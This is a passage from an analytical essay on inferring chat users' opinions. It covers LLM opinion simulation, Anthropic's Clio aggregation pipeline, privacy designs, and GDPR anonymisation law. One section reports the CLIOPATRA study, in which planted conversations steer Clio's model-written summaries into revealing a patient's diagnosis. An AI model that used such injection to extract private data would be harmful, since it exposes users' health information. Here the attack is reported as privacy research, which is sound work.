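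In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (ICLR 2026), Jahanparast, Hong and Chang tested how much of this information models contain. Earlier researchers had mostly judged a model by how likely it was to give each answer to a survey question. Jahanparast and colleagues also examined the numbers the model computes internally before it answers. They trained probes, small statistical models that use those numbers to estimate how a group's answers divide.

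Across 22 demographic groups and many topics, the internal estimates matched people's real answers 52 to 66 per cent better than the models' outputs did. Probing worked about as well as retraining the model on survey data and needed nearly 300 times less computing. The information appeared in the middle layers of the network, but much of it was lost in the final step, which turns internal numbers into words. Jahanparast and colleagues also found internal features that responded to particular groups. Altering these features moved the model's answers towards or away from the group's real ones, which showed that the features affected the output.

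A developer that relied on a model's stated answers would therefore underestimate what it could extract from the model. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026), which covers seven models and six elections, similarly reports that internal information can improve predictions of party preference. But a probe has to learn from real survey answers, so this kind of simulation still depends on survey participants. Even a large improvement on a poor estimate can leave a sizeable error. *Readable, Faithful, Used* also points out that Jahanparast and colleagues compared each group's estimate with that group's own answers, but did not test whether the model got the differences between groups right.

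The more recent *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) did test those differences. It reports that a simulation got the direction of group differences right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 per cent for a statistical model based on demographics. On average, about six in every hundred simulated answers would have had to change to match the real ones. However, the comparison of group differences used surveys from families the system had seen in training, and two rival methods came closer to people's real answers on new questions. The 84.3 per cent may therefore be optimistic for a new question about how an assistant should discuss assisted dying.

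Errors also affect some groups more than others. In one comparison in *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024), 25 per cent of Black respondents to an American election survey had chosen the last of five options, but only 0.2 per cent of the simulated ones did. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) compared models with 60 American groups and found that they reflected people over 65 and widowed people poorly. Both groups have a stake in how an assistant discusses dying. Those models are old, but *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that groups who disagree strongly in real surveys often get very similar simulated answers. Developers cannot see such errors from the simulation alone. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) recommends checking simulated respondents against real population data before basing decisions on them, so developers would still need the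 survey that the simulation was meant to replace.

### Clio, a working pipeline

Anthropic already uses a system that turns private chats into totals. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups similar answers into clusters.
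3. The system discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations.
4. A larger model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
5. Another model reads the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

Clio shows staff clusters of conversations and the size of each cluster, so they do not need to read the conversations themselves. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 19,476 invented chats whose subjects they knew, and it recovered the mix of subjects with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. When they checked a run on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters.

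The accuracy test covered the subjects of chats, not users' opinions, which are harder to infer. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask for every user's attitude to running, the model will supply one even when the chat contains no evidence. For example, it might infer that someone who asked for book recommendations prefers sitting down and so dislikes running. Similarly, a model asked for every user's attitude to assisted dying might infer one from a chat about a parish newsletter. The appendix recommends letting the model answer that there is nothing to report. That would make the totals more accurate, but they would cover only users whose chats contain some evidence of their views.

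Clio relies on several imperfect filters in a row rather than differential privacy, which Tamkin and colleagues say is hard to apply to written summaries. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could get past all the filters. They ran their own copy of the system on about 1,000 public chats and added invented medical ones. The attacker knew a patient's age, sex and one symptom, and planted chats designed to land in the same cluster as the patient's chat and make the summary reveal the diagnosis.

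With Claude models running the pipeline, the attacker identified the disease of 39 per cent of patients, compared with 22 per cent for an educated guess without the summaries. The risk was lower in larger collections of chats. When the attacker knew five symptoms and guessed only if the summary gave a clear answer, all its guesses were correct. It identified the disease of 26 per cent of patients among 1,000 chats, 8 per cent among 10,000 and 2 per cent among 100,000. Annamalai and colleagues also found that a model checking the summaries missed serious leaks.

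Anthropic considers such an attack possible but too difficult to be worthwhile. An outsider would have to plant conversations without knowing the study's question or dates, and the planted chats would have to survive random sampling and human review. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups study totals from about 250,000 conversations each. It also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify anyone from the results, and they could not. Annamalai and colleagues reply that when results are shared with more researchers, more people have a motive to attack and know when to do it. Both points seem fair to me. An average user in a large study runs little risk, but without differential privacy the company cannot promise any particular user that her chat is safe.

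Anthropic's list of privacy harms also includes learning something sensitive about the members of one recognisable local congregation, but not learning a pattern about a large population of anonymous users. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that totals could reveal sensitive information about a community without exposing any individual.

### The designs tested against five harms

The table assumes that the first three designs use predictions made from the chats of users who never answered a survey, and that the randomised answers come from people who chose to give them.

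| Design | Prediction made about a person | Prediction or answer exposed | Non-participants made predictable | Group misdescribed | People spoken for without a say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict, average, delete | Yes | Possible | Yes | Possible | Yes |
| Secure aggregation on devices | Yes, on her own device | Possible through exact totals | Yes, more widely | Possible, and harder to check | Yes |
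| Noise added to totals | Yes | Unlikely from the totals | Yes | Possible, especially for small groups | Yes |
| Randomised answers | No | Only as a weak clue | Slightly | Possible, especially for small groups | Only people who do not answer |
| Simulated population | No | No | Yes, through their groups | Most likely | Yes, everyone |

Averaging, secure aggregation and noise are applied only after a model has assigned each user a view. For critics who think the inference itself is wrong, these designs therefore repeat the wrong for every user. Keeping the score on the user's phone, where nobody at the company can see it, might weaken the objection for those who think privacy is lost only when somebody learns something. Randomised answers involve no prediction, because respondents know their own views. A simulation estimates a group's opinion, and it predicts an individual's opinion only if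 somebody applies the estimate to that person.

These designs were built to prevent exposure, and they do so fairly well. Their weak points are access during the run, exact totals that someone can subtract from one another, and chats that stay on the company's servers. Adding noise prevents the subtraction but doesn't protect raw scores that a developer forgets to delete. A developer can combine the methods, for instance by having each phone add a little noise before secure aggregation, so that the company never sees a score or an exact total. A simulation has no user scores to expose, although the language model may have memorised things people wrote in its training text.

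The average alone reveals little about any particular person. The danger to non-participants comes from the model used to produce it, which the developer could delete after writing its rule. Secure aggregation makes deletion harder, because the developer has to send the model to a million phones, and somebody could copy it from one of them and run it on a neighbour's letters. Group totals from randomised answers allow only a crude guess about any one person, much as a published poll does. A simulation needs no new model, since anyone who has a suitable language model and knows a person's age and religion can ask it what such people tend to think.

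All five designs can misdescribe a group. If a model is wrong about religious users, averaging its scores preserves the error, and adding noise doesn't correct it. Secure aggregation makes the error harder to find, because the developer cannot compare a user's score with her real answer unless she agrees to reveal both. Noise and randomised answers also add errors, which are largest in small groups, but the developer knows their likely size. Simulation is rated worst because no user supplies evidence that could correct a stereotype. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) reports that models tend to understate differences of opinion within groups, particularly marginalised ones.

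None of the technical protections gives anyone a say. If a developer averages the scores of a million users, those users are as unaware of their contribution as they would be if the developer had kept a file on each of them. People who give randomised answers do take part, but the developer still speaks for those who did not respond, as every pollster does. A developer who simulates people's opinions speaks for everyone without consulting anyone except the people whose surveys and writing trained the model.

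For a developer worried only about a list leaking, any of these designs is much better than a file of names. A developer that accepts the objection to inferring opinions can use only randomised answers or simulation, and simulation is more likely to misrepresent a minority's opinions.

### Whether a prediction that lasts a moment counts as processing

Making a prediction counts as processing under the GDPR even if the system deletes it within a second, and courts have held that even brief police surveillance can interfere with people's rights. In 2018 Germany's Constitutional Court reversed its own earlier ruling and held that automatic number-plate checks interfere with a driver's rights even if the system finds no match and deletes the plate number immediately. In *Bridges* (2019), the High Court in Cardiff took the same view of facial recognition cameras that discarded the faces of people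 who were not on a watchlist. Both cases concerned the police, so they apply to a private company only by analogy.

The EDPB states in its draft guidelines that producing anonymous data from personal data is itself processing, so it needs a legal basis and, for political opinions, an Article 9 exception. Deleting the predictions immediately counts in a developer's favour under Article 6, when a regulator weighs the developer's legitimate interest against users' interests, but it does not provide an Article 9 exception.

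Moving the calculation to users' phones probably doesn't avoid the GDPR either. The CJEU has held that an organisation can share responsibility for processing data it has no access to, if it helps decide why and how the data is processed. A developer that writes the model and chooses what the phones compute decides both the why and the how. The EU's ePrivacy Directive also generally requires consent to read information stored on a person's device, unless reading it is necessary to provide a service that person asked for.

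Randomised answers remain personal data if the developer stores them beside account names, because information about a person can be personal data even if it is wrong. But the developer can ask respondents for explicit consent when collecting their answers. A simulation that uses no user records raises few questions about users' data, and the main legal questions concern how the language model's training text was obtained.

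### When totals are anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. Under Recital 26, anyone deciding whether information is anonymous must consider every method that someone is "reasonably likely" to use to identify a person, including its cost, the time it takes and the technology available. The EDPB's draft guidelines turn this into three checks. The data should not contain a combination of details unique to one person, be matchable with other records about the same person, or support a "specific and meaningful" inference about an individual. Data that pass all three checks are anonymous, and data that fail any of them need further analysis.

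The risk of identification must be insignificant for everyone in the data, though it need not be zero. An average of a million predictions should meet that standard. The pair of totals that reveals Ana's predicted view fails it, at least when someone can see both totals and knows that she closed her account. The EDPB warns developers not to assume that nobody would want to do the subtraction.

Whether data are anonymous can also depend on who holds them, as the CJEU explained in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P) in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing EU banks, had asked a bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments about compensation, then sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. According to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), the court held that personal opinions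 necessarily relate to the people who express them, but that coded data are not always personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. The board still had to disclose the recipient to the people who commented, because it could identify them when it collected the data.

The ruling gives the assisted-dying developer little help. If the developer replaced account names with codes and gave the predictions to an independent university, they might be anonymous for the university. They would still be personal data for the developer, which could reverse the codes, and for any contractor processing them on the developer's behalf. According to Stalla-Bourdillon (2026), in *Cracking the Anonymisation Test*, the Commission's proposed change to the definition of personal data came from its own reading of this judgment. The member states rejected that change.

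A total can remain anonymous even when someone uses it to infer something about a person. The EDPB's example is the statement "Green is a popular colour". Someone might conclude from it that Connor likes green, and that conclusion is personal data about Connor, but the statement itself remains anonymous because it describes the whole population. To check whether a total is anonymous in this way, the EDPB suggests removing a person's records from the original data and seeing whether the same inference is still possible. This test is close to the idea behind differential privacy, and with it the regulators side with Dwork and other researchers who think that learning a general pattern violates nobody's privacy.

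The test can give odd results for groups. Suppose a developer publishes that 95 per cent of the members of a small church oppose assisted dying. If the developer calculated this figure from predictions about those members, it resembles the line manager's survey results and may be personal data about each of them. If the developer estimated it from a national survey of similar churches, it is more likely to be anonymous, even though a neighbour would learn much the same about a member's views.

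The guidelines are not final. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the public could comment until 30 October 2026. Even the final version will state only the regulators' view of the law, and courts may disagree with it.

### When a trained model is anonymous

A developer that deletes every prediction still has the model that made them. The EDPB (2024) said in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators should decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people whose data trained it, or obtain such data by asking it questions.

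In the assisted-dying example, those people are the 2,000 volunteers who gave survey answers and chats. The developer would have to show that nobody could recover a volunteer's answer from the model, and training it with differential privacy would help. But the opinion's test concerns the people in the training data, which doesn't include the million users whose views the model predicts. The model could be legally anonymous and still make good guesses about all of those users' views.

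The draft guidelines illustrate this with a bank that studies anonymous records of old loans and finds that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay. The bank then uses this pattern to rate a new applicant as high risk. The old records can remain anonymous because the applicant was never among them, but the rating is personal data about the applicant, and the bank needs a legal basis for it.

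Mühlhoff's proposal to regulate the building of models would close this gap. At present, a company can treat the model as anonymous, keep it for years and sell it. The GDPR applies again only when somebody uses the model on a person, and by then the buyer may be harder to find than the company that trained it.

### Totals that stay totals and totals attached to people

If the developer finds that 62 per cent of users want the assistant to explain the legal options, and writes one rule for everyone, the figure remains aggregate data, in line with Recital 162 on statistics. The developer still needs a lawful way to make the predictions behind the figure, but the figure itself raises no further problem under data protection law.

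If the developer instead finds that 70 per cent of parish writers oppose the idea, and has the assistant say less to each parish writer, it has applied a group statistic to individuals. Austrian Post did this when it recorded a marketing group's party preferences beside people's names. According to the EDPB, identifying someone means distinguishing her from other people in a way that makes it possible to treat her differently. An account holder who gets shorter answers because of what she seems to believe has been identified in this sense, even if the assistant doesn't know her name.

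A company that keeps the data behind an aggregate can also trace it back to individuals. Anthropic has used Clio both to describe how people use Claude and to find misuse. Before the 2024 American elections, Tamkin and colleagues used Claude to pick out conversations about politics and voting, then ran Clio on them. Staff examined worrying clusters, sometimes reading conversations, and removed accounts that had broken the rules, mostly by producing campaign material. Anthropic has good reasons to look for abuse, and it says it takes no automatic action based on clusters alone.

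The assisted-dying developer could trace a cluster of opponents back to their accounts in the same way. To prevent this, it would have to delete the link between clusters and accounts as soon as it had the totals, and give up investigating anyone the totals made it suspicious of. It could search for abuse with a separate system that has its own legal basis and excludes questions about users' moral views.
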